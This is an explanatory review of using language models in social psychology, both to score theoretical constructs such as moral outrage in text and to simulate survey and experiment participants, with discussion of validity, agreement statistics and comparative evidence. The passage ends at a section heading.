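# Testing social-psychological theories with language models: limits and safeguards

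## From a theory about people to a score on a text

Social psychology studies how people think about, feel towards and treat one another. Its theories concern prejudice, trust, moral concern and outrage, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from evidence such as questionnaire answers or the words of a post. For most of the field's history, the scores came from people, either participants who filled in rating scales or trained coders who read and labelled texts. In recent years, researchers have begun to use language models for both tasks. These are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict words, and users can instruct them in ordinary language to label or write a text.

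The idea that text is evidence about minds is much older than language models. Mihalcea, Biester and colleagues (2024) review two decades of work on it in *How developments in natural language processing help us in understanding human behaviour*. This work assumes that people talk about what occupies them and that their style reveals more than they intend. For example, when two people talk, the one with higher status tends to use "I", "me" and "my" less often. Using a score based on such words to test a theory is harder, because it requires several steps of reasoning, any of which can fail.

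### The chain from theory to conclusion

A theory yields a hypothesis, a claim about how two or more things should go together if the theory is right. At least one of those things is usually a construct, a quantity in the theory that nobody can observe directly. The researcher then chooses an operationalisation, a procedure that a person or a program can use to score each text for the construct. A statistic summarises the scores, and the researcher uses the result to draw a conclusion about the theory. The psychologist Paul Meehl named this sequence the "derivation chain". *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* takes up the term and warns that a test has unknown validity when researchers neglect the links in the chain. *The meaning of significance in data testing* sets out Meehl's argument that a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the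 assumptions or methods used in the test is wrong, so a defender of the theory can always blame the measure.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) is a good worked example because it documents nearly every step from theory to score. The theory was reinforcement learning, the principle that people repeat what brings them rewards. The main hypothesis was that Twitter users whose outraged posts drew more likes and shares on one day would post more outrage on the next. The researchers defined the construct, moral outrage, as feelings about a perceived violation of one's own morals, made up of emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt, and tied to reactions such as blame or a wish to punish. To operationalise it, they had people label 26,000 tweets by that definition and trained a classifier on the labels.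 The classifier was an older kind of program than today's language models, built for this one task. They then applied it to 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. When feedback for outrage doubled, outrage on the next day rose by about 2 to 3%.

The links from theory to score can fail in different ways. People who receive more likes post more of everything, so a rise in outraged posts alone could be explained without reinforcement learning. Brady and colleagues therefore adjusted for feedback on other posts and tested a more specific prediction, that feedback above or below what a user had come to expect would affect later outrage. Feedback above expectation raised outrage in both of their samples. The results for feedback below expectation differed between the samples, so that part of the theory got weaker support. The definition of the construct can also be too loose. If it left out the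 clause about morals, anger at a slow internet connection would count as moral outrage.

The researchers showed directly that the result depends on how outrage is operationalised. They ran a second classifier that detected negative sentiment in general, and its labels matched the outrage labels in only 29% of cases. When they repeated the main analysis with negative sentiment instead of outrage, the coefficient fell from 0.03 to 0.01 among politically engaged users and from 0.02 to zero among less engaged users. A team that had scored negativity and called it outrage would have reported that the theory failed for the less engaged users.

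The scores were wrong for about one tweet in four. Random errors mostly weaken an observed relation, but differential errors, which vary with a variable in the hypothesis, can create a false one. A regression on observed behaviour also cannot establish that likes caused the outrage. The causal evidence came from two experiments with 240 participants in a mock Twitter feed.

Brady and colleagues confined their conclusion to the expression of outrage and did not extend it to the emotion. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) supports that caution. The researchers messaged Twitter users within 15 minutes of a post and asked how outraged they had felt while writing it. Other people then read the same posts and judged the writers' outrage. Across two sets of writers, 133 and 200 people, the readers' ratings were about 0.6 points higher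 on a seven-point scale than the writers' own. Ratings of happiness showed no reliable gap. The writers may have understated their feelings, but a program that reproduced the readers' judgments perfectly would still be wrong about how outraged the writers said they were.

### What a language model does with a text

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model receives a passage with a word missing, often the next word, and assigns a probability to each candidate. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual word more probable. After a huge number of repetitions, the parameters encode in detail which words occur together, along with much about grammar, facts and how people express anger or affection. Most current models are then trained further to follow instructions.

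A prompt is the text that a user gives to a trained model. It steers the model's output without changing its parameters. *Text Psychometrics*, by Low, Mair and colleagues, includes an example prompt for psychological scoring. The prompt defines loneliness and gives sample phrases, has similar entries for anxiety, guilt and treatment, and instructs the model to score each from 0 to 1 and list the words that justify the score. Their sample text, by someone "feeling all alone", gets 0.84 for loneliness. The instrument is the whole procedure that produces this score: the model and its version, its settings, the prompt, and the rule for reading the answer. Strictly speaking, a researcher who rewords the prompt has therefore changed the instrument.

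Researchers use language models to label texts that people have written, assigning each one a category or a rating, as trained coders used to do. They also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or passages, with similar lists for similar meanings. Low and colleagues turn embeddings into scores by comparing each phrase of a text with phrases typical of a construct, such as "lonely" or "no one talks to me", and using the similarity of the closest match as the text's score. The method needs no labelled examples, but it assumes that closeness in meaning to the word "lonely" tracks loneliness.

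The remaining use replaces human participants with simulated ones, also called silicon samples. A researcher describes a person in the prompt, perhaps by age, sex and political party, and has the model answer a survey or take part in an experiment as that person would. Labels and embeddings can misrepresent a text, but they are based on something a person wrote. Simulated responses are connected to the people the theory is about only through the model's training text.

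### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which an instrument gives the same score on repeated measurement. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting that score as a measure of the named construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed the two on one scale, with reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. By that standard, comparing two runs of the same prompt, or two prompts that differ by a few words, tests reliability. Comparing the model's ratings with the writers' self-reports comes much nearer to testing validity.

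*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of construct validity. Some tests have an obvious outside standard. Researchers can check an aptitude test against later job performance (predictive validity) or a new test against an established one taken at the same time (concurrent validity). Content validity concerns whether the items sample the whole subject. Construct validation is needed when no standard or set of items fully captures the quality being measured.

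Their example is a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The first two correlations show what Campbell and Fiske call convergent validity, agreement with other measures of the same construct. The near-zero correlations help to rule out academic ambition. Discriminant validity rests on the same idea, that a measure should not agree closely with measures of different constructs.

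Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1934 study in which pupils rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test scored the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, while the two measures of any one trait correlated only between 0.10 and 0.16. The peer ratings mostly captured the habit of rating someone as good or bad overall. A language model that labels the same posts for anger, contempt and outrage could easily give each post similar scores on all three for the same reason, and a study that includes only one construct would not reveal the problem.

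Cronbach and Meehl tie the evidence for a test's validity together with the nomological network, the set of relations that a theory states between a construct, other constructs and observable things. A test counts as a test of anxiety if it behaves as the theory of anxiety requires. If an expected relation fails to appear, the fault may lie in the test or in the theory, and a single study cannot settle which. A researcher who cites a confirmed hypothesis as proof that the model's scores are valid, and cites the scores as proof of the hypothesis, has counted the same evidence twice.

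Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, drew the kinds of validity into one. Validity, in his account, belongs to the meaning of a score and never to the test as such, so no model is "validated" once and for all. He names two ways to go wrong. A measure may be too narrow, as when a prompt for outrage picks up insults and misses cold condemnation (construct underrepresentation). Or something foreign may move the score, such as swearing, dialect or the length of the post (construct-irrelevant variance). He also separates six aspects of construct validity, which translate readily to a model's scores for outrage:

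| Aspect | Question for a model's score of outrage |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the definition and examples cover every part of the construct? |
| Substantive | Does the label come from the process the theory describes, here the expression of a perceived wrong, or from surface cues such as capital letters? |
| Structural | Do the parts combine as the theory requires, so that anger without a moral violation does not add up to outrage? |
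| Generalisability | Does the score keep its meaning across topics, platforms and groups of writers? |
| External | Does the score show the expected convergent and discriminant relations with other measures? |
| Consequential | What follows from using the score, and does a flaw in the measure cause any of the harm? |

The substantive row is the hardest to fill for a language model. Researchers can ask the model why it chose a label, but Low and colleagues caution that its explanation can be plausible without describing what produced the label. They also report a stricter view, associated with the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, that correlations prove little and that a measure is valid when changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. To test a model's anxiety scores on that view, researchers would randomly assign people to a calming or a frightening task, have them write about how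 they feel, and see whether the scores differ between the two groups.

Human measures often fall short of these standards too. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers do what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. When a model disagrees with a human measure, the measure may therefore be at fault. Cronbach and Meehl allowed that a measure can become more trustworthy than the judgments first used to validate it, as the thermometer did when it replaced the sense of touch. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) makes a similar case for language models as detectors of moral content. The models found moral language that human coders had missed, and an independent expert agreed with the models on most of the disputed posts. But the expert examined posts on which the models had found much more than the coders,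 and the expert's reading is itself a human judgment, whereas the thermometer was accepted because it made other physical laws more regular.

### Three figures for agreement

Most studies that use models to label text report how well the labels match a human-coded sample, a set of texts that trained people have labelled. Suppose people label 20 of 100 posts as outraged, a model labels 25, and 15 posts are in both groups. People and model agree on those 15 and on the 70 posts that neither marked, so raw agreement is 85%. A program that never detected outrage would reach 80%.

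F1 leaves out the easy agreement on unmarked posts, so the program that never detects outrage scores zero. The model found 15 of the 20 true cases (recall 0.75), and 15 of its 25 positive labels were right (precision 0.60). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If the person and the model assigned labels at random, at the same rates as before, they would both mark a post 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time and both leave it unmarked 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, so they would agree 65% of the time. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57.

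Correcting for chance can sharply lower the measured agreement between a model and a human coder. *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses* (2026) compares one human coder with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the moral evaluation in posts about political violence in France and the United States, with 100 posts from each country. Raw agreement was 34% in one set and 50% in the other, but kappa, the chance-corrected measure, was only 0.065 and 0.150. Much of the disagreement came from a difference in labeling policy, with the coder marking posts "unclear" that the model labeled "condemn".

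For ratings on a scale, researchers use the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. Suppose a person rates the outrage in three posts 2, 4 and 6, and the model rates them 3, 5 and 7. The variance between posts is 4, the variance between the two raters' averages is 0.5, and there is no other variation, so the intraclass correlation is 4 / 4.5, or 0.89. A second version ignores constant differences between raters and gives 1. Which version to use depends on the hypothesis. Rating every post one point too high doesn't change their ranking, but it overstates how outraged people are.

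The figure also depends on how many raters are averaged. Brady and colleagues (2021) report an intraclass correlation of 0.88 for the averaged labels of eight experts, and 0.87 when their classifier replaced one expert. This is a lenient test of the classifier because one rater in eight has little effect on the average. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, the figure would still have been roughly 0.8 if the replacement had labelled at random.

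### Where researchers part ways

Some researchers argue that a well-instructed model can measure constructs in text about as well as trained people can, and at a scale people cannot reach. Some of them extend the claim to simulation, using the model's answers in place of participants'.

Critics reply that a model's output comes from its training text and prompt, and that calling it "prejudice" or "moral concern" does not make it so. They do not accept agreement with human labels as proof, because the labels are only indicators of the construct.

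Others would accept model output in a test of a theory only alongside human data, either a human-coded sample or real participants' answers to the same questions. The researcher can then use the human data to estimate the size and direction of the model's errors and correct the result.

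## The case for measuring theoretical variables in text with language models

Researchers who favour this kind of measurement point first to how much text is available. Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science*, put the number of people online at 5.4 billion and the average person's daily traffic at about 80 emails and 50 text messages. People write these messages for their own purposes, usually not for research, so the text is itself social behaviour. Much of it is also dated, so researchers can follow people through events that no laboratory could stage. Demszky, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using large language models in psychology*, suggest scoring what Reddit users write before, during and after a break-up, a death or a war.

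Trained coders can read only so many posts, and only in languages they know. Programs remove much of that limit, which matters for a field that has drawn most of its participants from rich Western countries. Large samples also make small effects easier to detect. The small rise in next-day outrage that Brady and colleagues found would be very hard to detect in a few thousand posts coded by hand. But large samples can still be unrepresentative, so ten million tweets give a precise estimate for Twitter but may give a poor one for other people. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that online text over-represents the young and people with extreme views, and that some accounts are bots.

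Demszky and colleagues argue that older programs treat a word as if it meant the same thing everywhere, whereas language models approximate its meaning in context. In March 2023 they asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, what the writer of "What if I'm not good enough for college?" was probably feeling. It answered fear, doubt and insecurity. None of those words is in the sentence, and the only word in it that might be on a list of emotional words is "good", which suggests a positive feeling.

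### Counting words

The best-known of the older programs is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which uses lists of words for categories such as negative emotion or causation and reports how often each category occurs in a text. Anyone can inspect the lists and recompute the score. But a word counts the same in a sincere sentence and an ironic one. Researchers correct the worst errors with rules, such as reversing any emotional word within three words of a negation, so that "not too happy" scores as negative. Such rules don't detect irony, so "just wonderful" still scores as positive when a passenger writes it about a cancelled train.

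Counting words can still test a theory that makes predictions about vocabulary. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm studies the theory that rice farming made some regions of China more collectivistic, meaning that people there put more weight on close relationships. Paddy rice needed shared irrigation and a lot of labour, so neighbours had to cooperate. A rival theory is that economic development makes people individualistic. The two theories make different predictions about southern China, which historically grew rice and is now richer on average than the north.

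In *What a billion words on China's Twitter reveal*, Talhelm describes a test on the posts of 800,000 Weibo users. The researchers treated words for broad human relationships, such as "humanity", as a sign of individualism, and people in rice areas used fewer of them. They also used fewer words of analysis, such as "therefore", and more words of agreement. Across all the LIWC categories, a province's history of rice farming explained about twice as much of the variation as its wealth or urbanisation.

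In *Can we use people's words to test for psychological differences?*, Talhelm tested whether the words measure collectivism. He compared each region's word use with known markers of collectivism: three-generation households, strict social norms, low divorce rates and scores on laboratory tasks. Most categories correlated with the markers in the expected direction. The balance of "I" against "we" did not, although several earlier studies had used "I" to measure individualism and "we" to measure collectivism.

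The check is useful but not very demanding. Rice and wheat regions differ on the markers, so almost any word that southerners use more often would correlate with the markers, whatever the word meant. Dialect was one possible explanation for the differences, but Talhelm reports that they remained when the team kept only Mandarin-speaking areas, which include both rice and wheat regions. The check also compares regions, so a word can be common in collectivistic provinces without being more common among the more collectivistic people within them.

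### Embeddings and trained classifiers

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or passages, make measurement less dependent on particular words. Feuerriegel and colleagues describe uses that a word list could hardly support, such as tracing how a word's associations shift over time or rating how novel an idea is by comparing it with a large body of earlier writing. They also caution against confusing words with concepts. "Freedom" may mean different things in different political communities, and a change in the words that appear around it may reflect new usage more than new beliefs.

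Closeness in meaning is an imprecise way to express a theory. Under a given theory, anger may count as outrage only if the writer perceives a moral wrong, and a distance between two lists of numbers cannot express that condition.

A classifier, such as the one Brady and colleagues built, can learn such a condition from hand-labelled examples. Some classifiers learn from the labelled texts alone. Others start as language models such as BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words. Researchers then train these models further on their own labels, which is called fine-tuning. In principle, a classifier can learn any distinction that the labellers draw consistently, even one they would struggle to put into words.

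Training a classifier takes many labelled texts. Brady and colleagues needed 26,000 labelled tweets for one construct, and a team that changes its definition must label again. Classifiers also perform worse on text unlike their training data. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, found that a BERT model trained on tweets did worse on Reddit comments than a GPT model with no task-specific training for several kinds of moral content. A classifier's quality also depends on who labels its training data. In *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, 600 people each labelled 12 short texts for resilience, empathy and positive or negative tone. Their accuracy depended on whether their reasoning or emotional abilities suited the construct, and labels from badly matched people weakened the models trained on them.

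### Writing the category into a prompt

A researcher using a prompted model writes the category into the prompt. Rathje and colleagues asked the model whether a post was offensive and told it to answer 1 or 0. For moral content, they included the definition in the question. Most of their prompts closely followed the instructions given to human coders, and for another language they only added its name. Researchers can therefore change the construct by writing a new sentence instead of collecting several thousand new labels, and they can include the theory's own conditions in that sentence.

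Supporters regard this as the main advance for theory testing because researchers can give the model the same definition that the theorist published. Supporters do not claim that the model will necessarily apply it. Feuerriegel and colleagues describe a trade-off in which word counts are easy to interpret but often inaccurate, while language models are accurate but give little insight into how they reach a label.

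Demszky and colleagues were enthusiastic about language models, but judged in 2023 that they were "not yet ready" for many of the most ambitious uses in psychology. When they had GPT-3 play a college adviser, it told a worried applicant to reduce stress and take breaks. Research finds that stress can also improve performance, but the model's advice reflected the common belief that stress is always harmful. A researcher who asks such a model about a psychological construct may therefore get the popular version of it. They recommend training the models further on examples that experts have chosen, then running experiments to test whether they work as intended.

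### How the methods compare

Three sets of comparisons quantify these claims. All use human labels as the standard and test models from 2024 or earlier, which their developers have since replaced.

Rathje and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on 15 sets of labelled text, with about 48,000 texts in 12 languages. The clearest comparison with word counting used 213 English news headlines that people had rated from 1 to 7 for sentiment and four emotions. These ratings were not publicly available, so they were probably not in the models' training data. Averaged over the five scales, GPT-4's ratings correlated 0.69 with people's, compared with 0.28 for the word lists with the negation rule added.

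That gap probably overstates the weakness of word lists. A headline has few words to count, and researchers validated LIWC partly against people's behaviour and self-reports, which nobody collected here. Still, scores from the models and the word lists correlated at only 0.12 to 0.38. Two teams could test the same hypothesis on the same headlines and reach opposite conclusions if one used a model and the other a word list.

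The models did less well than trained classifiers. On 14 sets of tweets, the best of three GPT versions for each set had an average F1 of 0.67, against 0.74 for the best classifier in the earlier literature. GPT scored higher on only three sets, even though choosing the best version for each set favours it a little. The models were weakest in languages with few speakers. For Tsonga, spoken by about 7 million people in southern Africa, the best GPT score was 0.45 and the classifier's was 0.61. Even so, a researcher with no labelled Tsonga tweets has no classifier to use, and GPT's score had risen from 0.28 two versions earlier.

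In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models on a broader set of about two dozen tasks from across the social sciences, 20 of which asked for labels, with up to 500 texts per task. They worded each task five ways and averaged the results. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The table gives F1 averaged over each task's categories.

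| Task | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance towards a topic | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Misinformation | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Emotion | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Empathy | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Type of implicit hate | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The best prompted model beat RoBERTa on five of the 19 tasks for which both have a score. One of the five was stance, where RoBERTa did barely better than guessing. To get these results, a researcher would also need to know which of 13 models to pick. GPT-4 was the best model on stance but scored 0.06 on empathy, far below chance.

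Ziems and colleagues explain that the models did well when a label had an everyday meaning, such as anger, and badly when experts had defined the categories in their own way. In the implicit hate dataset, a text counts as stereotyping only if it ties a group to particular characteristics. The OpenAI models tended to apply the label to any text that mentioned a group, and 86% of their false positives contained a term for one. Adding three or five worked examples to the open models' prompts brought only small and uneven gains. The distinction matters for theory testing because experts define many of the constructs in social psychology. For example, moral outrage as Brady and colleagues define it is narrower than what most people mean by being outraged.

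Some of the disagreement came from errors by the human coders. The team reread 50 posts on which every model disagreed with the human emotion label, and judged at least 18 of the human labels wrong.

The most recent comparison, *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, tests all the main methods except embeddings on the same three constructs. It uses tweets labelled for resilience, sentences from company earnings calls labelled for empathy, and financial news labelled for polarity (positive or negative tone). It measures performance by AUC, the chance, in per cent, that a method scores a text containing the construct higher than one that does not. Guessing would give an AUC of 50.

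| Method | Resilience | Empathy | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 71.6 | 67.1 | 71.6 |
| Classifier trained from scratch | 87.1 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.6 | 92.2 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta), prompted | 88.5 | 85.1 | 99.95 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), prompted | 94.9 | 94.4 | over 99.99 |

GPT-4o matched the fine-tuned classifier here, but the earlier GPT models in Rathje and colleagues' comparison mostly did not. Each prompt included a few examples, and the researchers tried five prompting techniques and kept the best for each task, so a first attempt would probably score lower. The word lists performed worst on every construct.

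The same researchers also used embeddings to sort the texts by how typical they were of their collection, split them into four groups and computed the AUC in each. For resilience, GPT-4o's AUC varied across the groups by about 3% of its average, and fine-tuned BERT's by 9%. If a method is accurate on ordinary posts but not on unusual ones, and unusual posts also attract more likes, its errors are differential and can create a false result. An instrument with a slightly lower average AUC but more consistent accuracy across texts may be safer for testing a theory.

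Their test of fairness is harder to interpret. On texts about health care, they compared how often each method gave a positive label, such as "anxious", to men and to women, and to white and non-white writers. GPT-4o's rates differed least between groups, and the researchers count that in its favour. But if women in the sample did write more anxiously, a good measure would show the difference. Fine-tuned BERT was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o on all four constructs in this test.

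Today's models probably measure these variables better on average, but an overall improvement does not guarantee an improvement on a particular construct. Across Rathje and colleagues' tasks, the mean F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.60 to 0.65 over three versions of GPT. On English sentiment, however, F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.63 to 0.62, because the newer versions more often labeled neutral tweets as positive or negative. Published research also lags behind the technology. *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses*, which appeared in 2026, used a small model from 2024.

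### Fixing the category before looking

Instead of choosing in advance what to look for, researchers can let a program find words that tend to occur together and then decide what each group means. Talhelm's team did this as well. One group consisted of place names around the city of Qingdao. Another contained "dream", "ideal", "pursue" and "decisive", and people in wheat areas used it more. The team named it "positivity/optimism" and suggested that people in wheat areas may think more about gains, and people in rice areas more about avoiding losses.

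That may be right, but it is a weaker test of a theory than the result for "humanity" and similar words. The theory predicted in advance that rice areas would use fewer of those words, so a higher rate would have counted against it. The team chose the name "positivity/optimism" after seeing the words in that group. If rice areas had used them more, someone could have called the group "shared striving" and fitted it to the same theory.

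Chance adds to the problem, because if a program returns 200 groups of words and two regions do not differ at all, about ten groups will still pass the usual 5% threshold, and researchers will be tempted to name those ten. Feuerriegel and colleagues therefore treat exploratory analysis as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test on other data. Talhelm's team applied its fixed categories to Twitter posts from Japan. The results for analytic words and words about broad relationships held up, but the result for words of agreement did not.

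One study can use both approaches. *Understanding gender and age differences in language use* examines 1.4 million posts by 8,728 Weibo users and 8,728 Facebook users, partly to test social role theory, which traces differences between men and women to the roles that society gives them. The researchers used LIWC's fixed categories and also searched the posts for words that the categories had missed. Results from the fixed categories can contradict the theory. The additional words can suggest how to extend it, but testing those extensions requires new posts.

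A prompt that names a theory's category allows a strict test of the theory only if the researcher stops editing it. Someone who rewords the prompt until the expected relation appears has found a pattern and then given it the theory's name. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* reports developing prompts on a third of each hand-coded dataset and then testing the final versions once on the remaining two thirds. This protects the estimate of how well the model matches the coders. To protect the test of the theory, researchers also have to settle the prompt before they compute any statistic that bears on the hypothesis.

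## The case for simulated participants and the evidence on it

A researcher can check simulated participants' answers only if someone also runs the study on people. Several teams have made that comparison, and their results agree fairly well on which findings a simulation reproduces and which it distorts.

### From a persona to a set of answers

A simulated experiment copies the parts of a human one. The prompt describes a person (the persona), presents the scenario for one experimental condition, and ends with a question and the permitted answers. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, rebuilt a human experiment this way. In the original, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. A control group of 278 saw only the headlines, and the other 244 also saw an AI system's label, such as "Unverified" or "Accurate".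 Hoq and Weninger wrote one prompt for each human rating. Each prompt gave the person's political affiliation and, where available, details such as age bracket, gender and education, followed by the headline and, for the group that saw labels, the label. The model replied with one number.

The treatment effect is the difference between the average rating with the label and the average without it. Hoq and Weninger ran the same statistical tests on the human ratings and the simulated ratings to see whether both sets led to the same conclusions.

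A single reply cannot show how much people differ. To get a distribution, a researcher can run the prompt many times at a temperature above zero, where temperature is the setting that controls how random the model's output is. Hoq and Weninger set it to zero so that others could repeat their results, but as a result, any two people with the same description who saw the same headline and label received identical simulated ratings. Alternatively, the researcher can ask the model for the probability of each answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tried both methods on survey questions.

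Personas range from a few demographic facts to long records of one person's life and opinions. A digital twin is a simulated participant modelled on a particular real person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares simulations given a full record, a summary of it, demographic facts alone, or no persona. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, advises researchers to go beyond demographic categories. He also describes a test in which models answered a personality questionnaire as adults from the United States and South Korea. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the two countries, but GPT-3.5 did not.

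In studies with several stages, the model also needs a memory so that its later answers can take account of the earlier stages. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reduces such studies to two operations, showing participants something and asking them a question, with ordinary program code to assign conditions and repeat rounds. The paper's tool reconstructs a study from its published description and flags missing or contradictory details. When 12 social scientists each rebuilt a study they knew well, they had to review 98 flagged problems in total. A simulation of a published experiment may therefore depend on details that somebody had to guess.

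### Why advocates expect it to work

Simulated participants are practical because they cost little, do not tire, and can be given any description, including that of someone hard to recruit. But their answers are useful only if they resemble the answers people would give.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) made the main argument for simulated participants in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 backstories of different kinds of Americans and compared the resulting "silicon samples" with human survey answers. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, prompts of this kind reproduced the overall patterns in US political surveys. Advocates call the underlying property algorithmic fidelity, which Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) defines as how well the relationships among ideas, attitudes and contexts in a model match those in human populations. The reasoning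 is that training text records which kinds of people tend to hold which views, so a model that has learned those relationships should give different answers when the prompt describes different people.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) replaced the short description with an interview. They interviewed more than 1,000 people, gave each transcript to a model, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports the result as 85% relative accuracy. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the model matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their answers, a model that matches 68% of the original answers scores 68 / 80, or 85%.

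Binz and colleagues (2025) went further by training a model called Centaur on people's responses in psychological experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) quotes their claim that such a model can "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tests this on 30 moral scenarios. The researchers changed a few words in each scenario to greatly alter its meaning, then compared people's answers with those of models. The models' answers, including Centaur's, diverged from people's. A model that has learned how people respond to one scenario may give nearly the same response to a similarly worded scenario with a different meaning.

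*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest argument. Political scientists have long run experiments on cheap online samples that do not represent the population, and the treatment effects often match those from representative samples. Simulated participants might be useful in the same way. The prompt contains both the scenario and the treatment, so the model has the information it needs to react to them. It is less clear whether the model represents the right mixture of people, but the direction of an average effect may not depend on that. The analogy is imperfect because an online sample consists of real people, so only the mixture can be wrong, whereas a model could also get the individual responses wrong.

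### The direction of an effect

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran the largest test of simulated survey experiments, reported in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The version published in *Nature* covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans before collecting data, which limits the chance that they reported only the results that worked. Hewitt's team prompted GPT-4 to respond as various Americans would and computed each effect by comparing the model's responses across conditions.

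The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The earlier working paper, based on a slightly different set of 476 effects, gives a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people asked to guess the results. It also made good predictions for studies that appeared after its training data ended, so memory of published results cannot fully explain its accuracy. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but still similar to those of pooled expert forecasters.

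Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, found a similar result for field experiments, which observe what people do in everyday settings. Their system predicted the outcomes of 276 such experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. It was least accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

Cui, Li and Zhou reran more than 150 published psychology and management experiments with simulated participants. They separated main effects, in which one factor changes the average answer, from interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a warning label might lower belief in a headline (a main effect) and do so more among people who dislike the headline's message (an interaction). Hoq and Weninger report that the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only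 46% to 63% of the interactions. An earlier version of the study, which *The AI interviewer* cites, used only GPT-4 and reproduced 76% and 47%, respectively. The simulations also did worse on studies that involved race or gender.

Most published experiments report an effect, so a program that declared every hypothesis confirmed would reproduce nearly all of their main effects. A high reproduction rate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that simulated participants respond as people do. Experiments in which people showed no effect are a better test, and in these Cui, Li and Zhou found that simulated participants often produced a significant effect.

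Suppose that 50 of 100 hypotheses are true and a simulation confirms 40 of them. If it also confirms 5 of the 50 false ones, 89% of its confirmations are right. If it confirms 30 of the false ones, only 57% are right, and the researcher has learned very little.

The November 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues extends the test from individuals to groups. It uses three foreign-policy experiments by Kertzer and colleagues (2022), each about a bias that could make leaders more hawkish:

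- In the first, participants choose a response to an epidemic after reading about either the lives it would save or the lives it would cost.
- In the second, they judge whether a damaging military incident was deliberate, and the number of deaths varies.
- In the third, they evaluate a proposal attributed to different sources, one of them an adversary.

In the human study, 760 people decided alone, 406 groups decided as equals, and 365 groups advised a leader who made the final choice. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play every member of the simulated groups, each with a persona based on the original survey. The simulated members read a shared chat, chose whether to add to it, and then recorded their decisions in private. The choice of a group of equals was its members' median decision, and the choice of an advisory group was its leader's decision.

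Among individuals, the simulation matched the human result in all three experiments, with an effect in the first two and none in the third. Without personas, GPT-4o also produced an effect in the third experiment, the same kind of false positive that Cui, Li and Zhou found. Among groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues found that four of the six also agreed on whether the effect was statistically significant. In one of the other two, human groups of equals saw more hostile intent when more people had died, but the simulated groups showed no clear effect. In the other, the effect was significant for simulated leaders but not for human leaders, and the two estimates had opposite directions.

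Matching the direction of five out of six comparisons is encouraging, but random guessing would match at least five about 11% of the time. The six comparisons also come from only three scenarios. The result is consistent with the larger studies of individuals, but would be weak evidence on its own.

### The size of an effect

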